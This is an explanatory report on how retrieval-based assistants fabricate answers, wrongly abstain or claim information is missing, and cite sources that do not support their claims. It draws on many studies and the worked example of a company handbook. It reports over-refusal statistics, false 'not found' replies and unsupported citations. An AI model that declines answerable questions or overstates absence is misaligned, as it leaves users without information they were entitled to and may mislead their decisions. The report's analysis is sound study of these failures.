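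GPT-5-mini shows that a company can train a model to abstain on most questions it would get wrong. But OpenAI released the model despite its lower accuracy, so test scores can't be the only influence. Another influence, according to Mohsin and colleagues, is that the people who rate answers during post-training tend to prefer confident ones.

The proposed scoring also has limits. As Kalai and colleagues concede, users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that includes one is less like ordinary use. The scoring also has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and a reply such as "probably 14 weeks, but check with Personnel" fits none of these well.

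### Whether the argument applies to an assistant with sources

Retrieval weakens the first premise, because a model with section 7.3 in its context can copy the figure for Marlow's adoption leave without having learned it in training. If the search misses that section, any figure the model gives is a guess, like guessing a stranger's birthday but with better odds. The same applies to almost every fact about the company, since a private handbook was probably never in the model's training data.

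The second premise holds with or without retrieval. Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument about grading applies to any language model, and that grading still rewards guessing whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer. Suppose Marlow tests its assistant on 100 questions. The search finds the right passage for 88, and the model answers those correctly. If it also guesses on the other 12 and gets three right, it scores 91, while a model that abstains on those 12 scores 88. If each error loses three points, the guessing model's score falls to 64.

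The SimpleQA experiments supplied no passages, so they don't show how strong this incentive is in a real assistant. Mohammadi's pilot is closer to that situation because it did supply material, and one added instruction stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from filling gaps in it. The model could therefore abstain, but often didn't until the instructions made clear that it should. A later section compares current fabrication rates, which depend on the test as well as the model.

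### A default of declining

Researchers have begun to trace what makes a model answer or decline. They look for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to a recognisable idea, such as a sport or a person's name. They can then strengthen or weaken a feature to see whether the answer changes.

The most detailed account concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported testing it with an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When they had it complete a sentence about which sport Batkin plays, as a base model would, it wrote "Pickleball". When they prompted it as an assistant with the same question, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure.

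In the second case, one group of features pushed the model to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed it. The "can't answer" features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers "Basketball".

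To test this, the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, occasionally chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan question, it sometimes wrote words that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

| State of the "can't answer" features | The model knows the fact | The model does not know the fact |
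|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | Correct answer | Fabrication |
| Still active | False abstention | Justified abstention |

The "known answer" features can misfire without any intervention by researchers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. Some of these features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had declined without this suppression when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

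Recognising a person's name therefore doesn't mean that a model knows a particular fact about them. A model may decline a question about an obscure person but invent an answer about a famous one, because recognising the famous name is enough to make it answer. This may be one reason people find fabrication hard to predict.

Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found features for known and unknown entities in Google's Gemma 2 models, and showed that these features affect a model's assessment of whether it can answer. Two research groups have therefore found similar mechanisms in models from different companies. But the researchers who studied Claude concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

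The Claude examples also contained no retrieved text, and having handbook passages in the context could change whether the model answers. At Marlow, the model might not recognise the company's name but would recognise the subject of adoption leave, and nobody has shown which would matter more.

### What retrieved text changes inside the model

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, studied that effect in three open-weight models: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B. They recorded each model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last token of the input, just before the model began to answer. They compared this state with and without a retrieved passage in the input.

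The passages were of three kinds. Relevant ones contained all or part of the answer, related ones covered a similar subject but didn't help answer the question, and random ones came from a search for a different question. Yeh and Li called a question easy for a model if the model could answer it correctly without any passage, and hard if it couldn't.

Random passages moved the models' internal state furthest, even though they contained nothing useful, and the models abstained much more often when the state had moved a long way. This shift largely disappeared in the base versions of the models. The table shows how post-training changed Gemma's answers on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. The remaining replies were abstentions.

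| Question and passage | Base model: correct | Base model: wrong | Post-trained: correct | Post-trained: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, relevant | 92.4% | 4.2% | 90.4% | 6.5% |
| Easy, related | 79.5% | 15.8% | 8.5% | 29.7% |
| Easy, random | 89.4% | 6.8% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Hard, relevant | 52.5% | 35.6% | 65.2% | 27.8% |
| Hard, related | 14.8% | 72.4% | 0.7% | 25.1% |
| Hard, random | 15.6% | 65.4% | 0% | 1.9% |

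Post-training almost eliminated Gemma's wrong answers to hard questions paired with a random passage, but it also made Gemma abstain on 97.6% of the easy questions it could have answered with no passage. A smaller model, told to answer only from the context, behaved the same way in Fasolino's test with off-topic passages.

When given a related passage, the post-trained Gemma gave wrong answers to 25% to 30% of questions, compared with at most 2% when given a random one. The internal states suggest that related passages are harder for a model to distinguish from relevant ones. A model processes its input in a series of layers, and in Llama 4 Scout the states for random passages were separate from the others by layer 23. Those for relevant and related passages stayed mixed until about layer 35 and still overlapped at the end. So if Marlow's search returns the rules on sick leave, the model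 is more likely to take a number from them than from the canteen menu, which it will probably detect as irrelevant.

Relevant passages moved the final state surprisingly little, even on hard questions. Yeh and Li infer that the later layers rely more on knowledge stored in the model's parameters and limit the effect of the retrieved text. This inference calls for caution, because the models had failed every hard question without a passage, yet Gemma got 65.2% of them right with a relevant one. The text must have had a large effect on the answers, so a small movement at one token can evidently accompany a large change in what the model writes. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because a "relevant" passage could contain only part of the answer.

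Models often kept answering when one relevant passage was mixed with several unhelpful ones. When Yeh and Li added three related passages to the relevant one, Gemma's accuracy on easy TriviaQA questions fell from 90.4% to 82.6%, but stayed far above the roughly 8% it scored with related passages alone. They conclude that retrieving more passages can be worthwhile if it improves the chance of including a relevant one. That advice is less safe for hard questions. Llama 4 Scout answered 62.8% of the hard TriviaQA questions correctly with only a relevant passage, but 43.8% with all 20 retrieved passages.

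Models also differ in how readily they decline. When given random passages, Llama 4 Scout still answered 38.8% of its easy TriviaQA questions correctly and Qwen3-Next-80B answered 33.9%, compared with 1.7% for Gemma. On PopQA, which includes many questions about less famous people and things, all three fell below 1%. The direction of the effect may be general, but its size depends on the model, the questions and probably the instructions.

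None of these studies examined the internal workings of the leading models of December 2026. The work on Claude traced what produced the first word of an apology, and Yeh and Li measured a single moment before the answer began. A newer model that writes out its reasoning, finds that information is missing and searches again has many more chances to change its answer, and these experiments can't show how often it does.

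## When an assistant says the information is not there, and it is

When the search misses section 7.3, the assistant may invent a figure for adoption leave or tell the employee that the handbook doesn't give one. The false "not found" reply is often harder to check. The employee can compare an invented "20 weeks" with the page the assistant cites, but a "not found" reply usually cites no page, and it gives the employee a reason to stop looking.

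### Four statements that sound alike

Users tend to hear the same message in four replies that make different claims and need different evidence:

- "I don't know" is about the model. It needs only the lack of a confident answer.
- "I did not find it" is about the search. It needs a search that ran to the end, so an error code is not enough.
- "These documents do not contain it" is about the files. The assistant has to read all of them, or search them so well that a miss is very unlikely.
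- "It does not exist" is about the world. It needs a source that would mention the thing if it existed, such as a complete list of Marlow's benefits, or one that rules it out directly.

Suppose the assistant searches Marlow's files and finds nothing about adoption leave. The table shows which replies would be true in three versions of the company.

| Reply | The search missed section 7.3 | Nobody uploaded the chapter | Marlow gives no adoption leave |
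|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know how much leave you get" | True | True | True |
| "I did not find a figure" | True | True | True |
| "The files do not give a figure" | False | True | True |
| "Marlow has no adoption leave" | False | False | True |

An empty search result supports no claim stronger than "I did not find a figure." An employee who reads that reply while deciding whether to ask for unpaid leave may still act as if the assistant had said Marlow has no adoption leave.

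A policy refusal can look like a "not found" reply, but it doesn't claim that the information is missing. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text among the retrieved passages could make a model refuse a harmless question.

### How much a failed search proves

Suppose employees ask 1,000 questions and the handbook answers 900 of them. If retrieval recall is 80%, the search misses the passage for 180 of those 900. It also finds nothing for the 100 questions that the handbook doesn't answer, which makes 280 failed searches. An assistant that replied "The handbook does not cover this" after every failed search would be wrong 180 times out of 280, or 64% of the time.

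In general, if p is the probability that the documents contain the answer and r is retrieval recall, then

P(absent | nothing found) = (1 − p) / [(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

With 99% recall, the search misses only nine of the 900 answers, and the probability that an answer is absent after a failed search rises to 100/109, or 92%. This probability also depends heavily on how likely the answer was to be there before the search.

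| Share of questions the documents answer | Recall 80% | Recall 95% | Recall 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36% | 69% | 92% |
| 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

So when a handbook is likely to answer a question, a failed search is only weak evidence that the answer is missing. If the handbook covers 90% of questions, Marlow would need a search with recall of about 99.4% to be 95% sure after a failed search that the answer isn't there.

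Searching again helps if the second query would fail for different reasons than the first. If two independent searches each have 80% recall and both find nothing, the probability that the information is absent rises from 36% after the first search to 74% after the second. But if section 7.3 is a scanned image that the software can't read, a second query adds nothing.

The formula also assumes that the model identifies the right passage whenever the search returns it. If the model misses one in ten of these passages, the assistant finds only 72% of the answers that exist, and the probability that a "not found" reply is correct falls to 28%.

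Search does even worse on questions that need several facts. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested a search on 2,255 questions about news articles, each needing two to four facts. The top ten passages held at least one of the facts for 82% of questions but all of them for only 19%. Suppose the documents answered 90% of such questions, and an assistant reported an answer missing whenever it lacked any of the facts. The answer would actually be missing for only 12% of the questions it reported, compared with 10% of all questions. The search compared embeddings once and did no reranking, so a better system would probably find more.

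The proportion of answerable questions affects a model's verdicts in the same way. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) let models reply "Not Enough Information" when checking politicians' claims. The search had returned the matching article summary for 97% of the claims, so that reply was rarely justified. Few of the models' "Not Enough Information" replies were right, and the models missed many of the cases where the summary was absent. The test is hard to do well on because even if a model caught every claim without a summary, wrongly giving the reply for 3% of the others would make about half of its "Not Enough Information" replies wrong.

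### When the model sees only part of the documents

Banerjee and colleagues also measured how often models call an answerable question unanswerable. They took questions about research papers and mixed each paper with ten others from the same field. The questions identified the right paper as a researcher might, by an author's surname or two or three words of the title. Each model answered the questions once with three retrieved paragraphs and once with all 11 papers in its context. The table shows how many of the 38 answerable questions each model called unanswerable.

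| Model | Three retrieved paragraphs | All 11 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 6 |

That is 24% to 40% of questions with the retrieved paragraphs and 13% to 18% with the whole papers. The numbers are small, but all five models made fewer of these errors with the whole papers. Three open-weight models showed the same pattern on 150 answerable questions, with rates of 21% to 33% for paragraphs and 7% to 12% for whole papers. Three paragraphs is a tight limit, and an assistant that gives the model 20 chunks would probably make fewer of these errors.

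When the search had missed the right paragraph, "unanswerable" was a correct reply for the three paragraphs the model had. But someone who had uploaded 11 papers would take it to mean that none of them contained the answer.

An average score can hide an increase in false absence claims. The test also included 12 questions that the papers didn't answer, and a model that often replies "unanswerable" will get more of those right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.6 out of 1 over all 50 questions with either kind of input. But with the retrieved paragraphs, it made twice as many false absence claims, while its score on the unanswerable questions rose from 0.58 to 0.83.

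One way to separate the two errors is to ask each question both with and without the correct answer available. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) does this with multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Abstaining is a mistake when the correct answer is among the options, and choosing any answer is a mistake when a wrong option has replaced it.

### When the model overlooks text it has

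Even with all 11 papers in its context, each model wrongly called at least five of the 38 questions unanswerable. Better search can't fix these errors, because the model already had the text.

An older explanation is that models get "lost in the middle", meaning they use facts near the start or end of a long input better than facts halfway through. Leading models have largely overcome this on simple lookups. Banerjee and colleagues hid two facts, such as a company's new product and the city where the company is based, in a long list of unrelated sentences and asked a question that needed both facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly at least 98% of the time at every length tested, up to a million characters.

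In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 still did worst when the supporting sentence was near the middle of the input, even though inputs were only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long. Success on simple lookups is also a poor guide to performance on harder tasks. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. The leading models did well on several of the basic versions of the tasks, but performance fell sharply as the tasks got harder.

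Assistants can miss information when the question and the text use different words. In another test by Banerjee and colleagues, a long book extract contained the sentence "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years." The question was which character cannot eat Brandade, a dish of salted cod. The question and the sentence share no useful words, so the model has to recognize that vegans don't eat fish. Even when the extract also explained what was in the dish, accuracy was 79% for GLM-5.2, 28% for GPT-OSS-120B and 12% for a small Nemotron model. Marlow's assistant faces a similar problem when an employee asks about time off "when my foster son legally becomes mine", because section 7.3 refers to adopting a child.

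The models seem able to find some of the text they overlook. Telling Claude Sonnet and Gemini models to cite the lines they used raised their accuracy by 9 to 19 percentage points on the book extracts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. It didn't help GPT-OSS-120B.

The layout of the text can also cause false abstentions. *LIT-RAGBench* split tables that were too long for a single chunk into pieces, repeated the column headings in each piece and shuffled the order. Nearly all the models failed to extract the right data, and they often abstained even though every piece was there. Language made a difference too. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly abstained on 14.8% of the answerable questions in Japanese and 37.0% of the same questions in English translation.

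The newest models' performance drops less when they have to read a whole document. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,452 questions about PDFs such as financial reports, manuals and research papers, and gave each model either just the pages with the evidence or the whole document.

| Model | Evidence pages only | Whole document | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 79.1% | 2.6 points |
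| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2% | 78.9% | 2.3 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 75.4% | 4.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 56.0% | 18.0 points |

The models read documents of more than eight pages in batches and then combined their findings, so the test did not show how they handle a single very long input. About a third of the questions in the full dataset concern a single-page document, for which both conditions supply the same page. The loss on long documents is therefore probably larger than the table suggests. The scores also count errors of every kind. Even with only the right pages, the best model missed almost a fifth of the available marks, so the newest models now seem to lose more marks by misreading a page than by overlooking it.

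### When the instructions offer "none" as an answer

An instruction meant to prevent invented answers can cause false "not found" replies. In *One ruler to measure them all*, Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025) hid a sentence giving a "magic number" in a book and asked models to find it, in 26 languages. When they added a sentence telling the models to answer "none" if no such number existed, average accuracy at 128,000 tokens fell by 32%, even though the number was always there.

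Many of the errors were false "none" replies, especially from OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Kim and colleagues suspect that the extra sentence makes models too cautious, or that the models were trained on many versions of this task in which the number was always present. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the drop may be different for current ones. Still, a developer who adds such a sentence should test it on questions whose answers are in the text as well as on those whose answers are missing.

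Noticing that something is missing may also be a different skill from finding something that is there. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged 71.2% on a score that penalises both missed lines and wrongly listed ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6%.

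When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems instead of removing lines, all three models they tried scored about 99.5%. The researchers suggest that models do worse on deleted lines because a deletion leaves no tokens for attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh the tokens in its input against one another, to pick out. In support of this, putting a marker such as "missing line" in each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average.

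This evidence applies only indirectly to a handbook question, because Marlow's assistant has no complete copy to compare with the files. Newer models may also do much better on the test. But a model's success at finding hidden facts doesn't show that its reports of missing facts are reliable.

### When irrelevant text hides what the model knows

A model may also decline to answer a question it could have answered without any documents. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes four knowledge states, based on whether the model knows the answer and whether the retrieved text contains it.

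| | The text supplies the answer | The text does not supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | Answer | Answer from memory |
| The model does not know it | Answer from the text | Abstain |

To find out what a model knew, they asked it each question many times without any text. If it was right often enough, they classed the question as one it should answer. They then calculated the false abstention rate as

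B / (A + B + C)

where A is the number of these questions that the model answered correctly, B the number it declined and C the number it got wrong. Questions the model didn't know are left out, so declining those doesn't raise the rate.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, never declined to answer questions it knew the answers to when it was given no passages. It declined 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant passages, and none when one of the ten contained the answer. Yeh and Li saw a similar effect when they gave the post-trained Gemma random passages.

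With the irrelevant passages, Qwen abstained falsely and also gave wrong answers to 50% of the questions within its knowledge, up from 21.7% without any text. It answered only about one in seven correctly.

One good passage also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Zhou and colleagues measured confidence by asking a question 16 times and taking the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so a lower score is better. For a Llama model on English questions, the score was 0.127 with no text, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages and 0.026 when one of the ten was good. Part of that improvement comes from the questions becoming easier, because a model that is confident and nearly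 always right gets a low Brier score.

Zhou and colleagues then tried two kinds of extra training. R-tuning trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. In-context fine-tuning trains it on examples that include retrieved passages, which may be good, irrelevant or a mix of the two. The first three columns show how often each version of Qwen declined questions it could answer. The last shows the share of all questions that it answered correctly or rightly declined when every passage was irrelevant.

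| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | No text | Ten irrelevant passages | One good, nine irrelevant | Overall score, ten irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0% | 35.5% | 0% | 29.0% |
| R-tuning | 10.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% | 45.7% |
| In-context, irrelevant passages | 3.9% | 27.0% | 17.1% | 62.0% |
| In-context, good passages | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40.0% |

With irrelevant passages, R-tuning nearly doubled false abstention, while both forms of in-context training reduced it. The version trained on good passages reduced it to zero, but only by never abstaining, even on questions it didn't know the answer to. The version trained on irrelevant passages had the best overall score in that condition, but it was too cautious when the search worked, declining 23% of all questions even though one passage contained the answer to each. Marlow would need to know how often its search fails before choosing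 between these two versions.

### What retrieved text cost and what it prevented

Fasolino also gave Llama 3.1 8B the passages that a search normally returned and again told it to answer only from the context. It got fewer questions right than it had with no text.

| Text given to the model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 16.3% |
| Retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
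| True but off-topic passages | 0% | 100% | 0% |

One question asked which team Colin Kaepernick, the American football player, had played for. The model replied "San Francisco 49ers" when given no text, but "Not enough information" when given retrieved passages that didn't contain the answer. In all, Fasolino found eight questions that the model answered correctly from memory but failed with retrieved text.

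The retrieved text also reduced wrong answers by about six percentage points, roughly as much as it reduced correct ones. Some of the abstentions were justified. For example, the collection didn't include the number of escalators in the Burj Khalifa, so the instruction required the assistant to decline that question.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the model needed a different instruction when it had no text. The questions were also mostly about famous people and places that probably appeared in its training data. Without the text, it would have been able to answer far fewer questions about a private handbook.

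### Where strict abstention makes sense

Strict abstention is unhelpful on the Kaepernick question, but it often suits an assistant that answers from particular files. Most contracts have a termination clause, so if a lawyer asks whether a particular contract has one, a model relying on general knowledge could report a clause that isn't there.

*LIT-RAGBench* invents its companies and products so that general knowledge can't supply the answers. When the researchers removed the evidence, many models answered anyway with plausible claims. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly abstained most often, but it also did best on unanswerable questions, correctly abstaining on 95% to 97% of them. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly abstained on only 2.8% of answerable questions, but it handled just 78% to 87% of the unanswerable ones correctly. Sonnet 4's pattern may be better for a company if an invented contract term could cost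 it far more than an unnecessary search by staff.

However, strictness makes search quality more important, because a missed passage then leaves the question unanswered. Setiawan's tests showed that strictness also gives little protection against false passages.

When a search fails, a strict assistant can at least list the terms it searched for and say that it has not read the whole handbook, rather than wrongly claim that the information is not there. The employee can then try other terms, knowing that the answer may still be in the handbook. A general assistant could also name Kaepernick's team from memory, in a separate sentence that says the answer did not come from the files.

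## Whether a citation supports the claim it follows

An answer with a link is easier to check than a "not found" reply, but only if the linked page supports what the assistant wrote. In studies from 2025 and 2026, the share of unsupported claims ranged from about one in twenty to about half, depending on the assistant, the questions and how the researchers counted.

### Four properties of a citation

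For a citation to be useful, its source must exist, address the claim's topic and support the claim. A reader may also assume that the model used the source to reach its answer. In each row of the table, Marlow's assistant has told an employee that adoption leave is 14 weeks.

| What the assistant cites | Exists | On topic | Supports the claim | Used for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 19.4 of a handbook with 12 chapters | No | No | No | No |
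| The canteen menu | Yes | No | No | No |
| A page stating that adoption leave is on full pay, with no length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Section 7.3, added after the model had produced "14" from memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Section 7.3, from which the model took the figure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model can also use a source that doesn't support its answer. If it takes "ten weeks" from the rules on sick leave and cites them in an answer about adoption leave, the citation correctly shows where the number came from, but the answer is wrong.

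In early 2025, AI search tools often cited sources that didn't exist. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight of these tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to the results, which Columbia Journalism Review published that March. In 200 queries to Grok 3, 154 citations led to error pages. DeepSeek attributed 115 of its 200 excerpts to the wrong source.

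Software can prevent invented web addresses by copying real ones from the search results, but a real page may still not support the claim it is cited for. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the ordinary search results, included an instruction to keep the child awake, but none of the pages cited for that instruction contained it.

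### Citation precision and citation recall

Two measures summarise how well citations support a whole answer. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they follow. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing support that get it from their citations. Here is an invented answer from Marlow's assistant:

| Sentence | Sources cited | Sentence supported? |
|---|---|---|
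| Adoption leave is 14 weeks. | Section 7.3 (supports it); benefits summary (supports it) | Yes |
| It is on full pay. | Section 7.3 (supports it); overtime rates (do not) | Yes |
| You need 26 weeks of service. | None | No |
| You must give eight weeks' notice. | Sick leave rules (do not support it) | No |
| You can take the leave in two blocks. | Section 7.5 (supports it) | Yes |

Four of the six citations support their sentences, and three of the five sentences have support:

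citation precision = 4/6 ≈ 67%

citation recall = 3/5 = 60%

Neither figure measures truth. The sentence about 26 weeks of service is correct, but it lowers recall because it has no citation.

An assistant can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it kept only its first citation, precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 20%. If the 90-page handbook contained all five facts, the assistant could score 100% on both measures by linking every sentence to the whole handbook, but the employee would still have to find the right paragraphs.

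Researchers also have to decide how to score sentences that need two sources. For example, "You qualify for 14 weeks because you joined in 2019" needs both the handbook and the employee's personnel record. Neither source supports the whole sentence alone, so a strict count would mark both citations as failures even though together they support it.

### True answers with useless links, false answers with good ones

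A correct answer can cite sources that don't confirm it. For the New York Times, the start-up Oumi examined 4,326 Google searches, first with AI Overviews running on Gemini 2 and then on Gemini 3. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that could not be verified from the linked sources also rose, from 37% to 56%.

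Together, these figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable fell from about 54% to 40%. The newer model was better for people who never open the links, but those who check them were more often unable to confirm a correct answer.

Google says the study has "serious holes". Oumi used its own model to assess whether the sources supported each sentence, then adjusted the results for the model's error rate on cases that people had checked. The Miami Herald explains that an answer counted as "ungrounded" if the linked sites did not completely support it, so a single unsupported detail could make an otherwise well-sourced answer fail.

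A cited page can also fully support a claim that is false. If the old edition of Marlow's handbook is still in the files, an answer of "10 weeks" that links to it is supported but wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna made the same kind of error when it gave an outdated answer about PayPal's chief executive. Checking a citation means comparing the answer with the cited page, so it can't detect an error that appears in both.

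Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, measured how well sources supported the assistants' answers separately from how credible the sources were. They took 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles, on subjects such as health, climate change and Russia's war in Ukraine. They asked four assistants about each claim in six ways, three written as if by someone checking the claim and three as if by someone who believed it. To measure support, they had a language model compare the facts in the answers with extracts from the cited pages. To measure credibility, they relied mainly on Media Bias/Fact Check's website ratings.

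| Assistant | Facts supported by cited sources | Rated sources that were credible | Chats citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.0% | 86.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 71.4% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 75.2% | 14% |
| Qwen Chat | 74.1% | 80.0% | 4% |

Qwen Chat's sources were more credible than GPT-5's but supported fewer of the claims they were cited for. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per chat, compared with six for Perplexity, so it had many more chances to include a bad one. On the war in Ukraine, the assistants together cited around 130 disinformation sources, about three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

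Low-credibility sources had little effect on most answers, and at most 1.4% of any assistant's facts depended on them. Qwen Chat was the least predictable, because when it cited such a source, about 60% of the facts in that answer depended on one.

The data come from the second half of 2025, and one model, a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, made all the judgements about support. The researchers gave it only the five 500-character extracts that best matched each fact, so it may have missed support elsewhere on a page. But when a passage in an answer had no citation of its own, they compared it with every source cited in the chat, which probably raised the scores.

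### One claim in nine in Google's AI Overviews

The largest of these studies, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), covers the assistant that people are most likely to encounter without choosing to. The researchers ran 55,393 searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, using terms that Google listed as trending in the United States. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

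Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning split the overviews into 98,020 single facts, then compared each with the text of all the pages cited in the same overview, typically about eight.

| Verdict | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, as a cited article reports |
| Loosely supported | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10.30 pm, which readers could only infer from the sources |
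| Sources conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film, though one source gives 2023 |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, though the sources describe a flyby |
| Not mentioned | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS, which no cited page mentions |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. Facts that no source mentioned were 2.6 times as common as facts that a source contradicted. Some of the unmentioned facts may well be true, but a reader can't confirm them even by opening every link.

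The 11% may be too high because the researchers did not collect text from sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which overviews often cite. More than half of the contradicted and unmentioned facts came from overviews that cited at least one such site. If those sites supported all these facts, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

Some pages also changed before the researchers could copy them. An overview might have given the correct temperature at noon, but the weather page showed a different one when the crawler copied it hours later. Only 48% of the facts in the climate category counted as supported, largely for this reason.

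Comparing each fact with all the cited pages is more lenient than checking only the page linked beside it. If an overview links a fact to the wrong page but another of its eight pages confirms it, the fact still counts as supported. The test therefore measures whether the sources as a group contain the information, and a user who clicks the link beside a sentence may find support for it less than 89% of the time.

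The model's verdicts seem reliable. Two people checked 100 of them, 20 from each category, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had overstated how clearly a source supported a fact. The checkers found no supported facts that the model had wrongly labeled as contradicted or unmentioned.

### The same product on health questions

A second study of AI Overviews, also from 2026, produced much worse figures. Between 16 and 18 September, Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI compiled to test AI models. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions. HallOumi, Oumi's claim-checking model, compared each cited statement with the pages cited for it.

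HallOumi classified 47.1% of these statements as supported. On 100 statements that people also checked, it classified 54% as supported, compared with 67% for the people. After correcting for this difference, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of cited statements had support, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The corrected figure of 56.7% indicates how far to trust a sentence that has a link. It leaves out factual statements with no citation, which made up 20.8% of all statements in the overviews. Counting those as unsupported would lower the supported share to about 40%, a measure closer to citation recall.

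Overviews also cited no sources more often on high-risk questions (about 17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%). This is partly because HealthBench questions can be very long. For single questions of 44 words or fewer, overviews without sources were rarer and less concentrated among the high-risk questions.

Xu and colleagues found the lowest share of unsupported facts, 5.2%, in overviews about health. But they had only 74 health overviews, and the trending searches they used were usually a few words long, while half of the HealthBench questions had at least 31 words. An overview may therefore be well supported when someone looks up a disease in the news but not when they describe their own symptoms in a paragraph.

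### Older results on news and medicine

The best-known test of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity produced in May and June 2025.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing issues were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy issues at 20%. A sourcing issue could be a claim that the cited source did not support, a source the journalist could not verify, or no source at all.

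Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate of significant sourcing issues. It had such issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would have been about 18%.

When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini credited a Radio France programme but linked to a video from the Telegraph, a British newspaper. The video contained none of the information in the answer. The programme was also satire, but Gemini presented it as news, an error that a correct link would not have fixed.

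The test may have made sourcing harder. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users would not add. This instruction may have made the assistants more likely to credit a broadcaster for something they had found elsewhere.

A 2025 study by Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

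### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The studies counted different things and compared them with different texts, so ranking their results would not show that one assistant is several times worse than another.

| Study | What it counted | What it compared that with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
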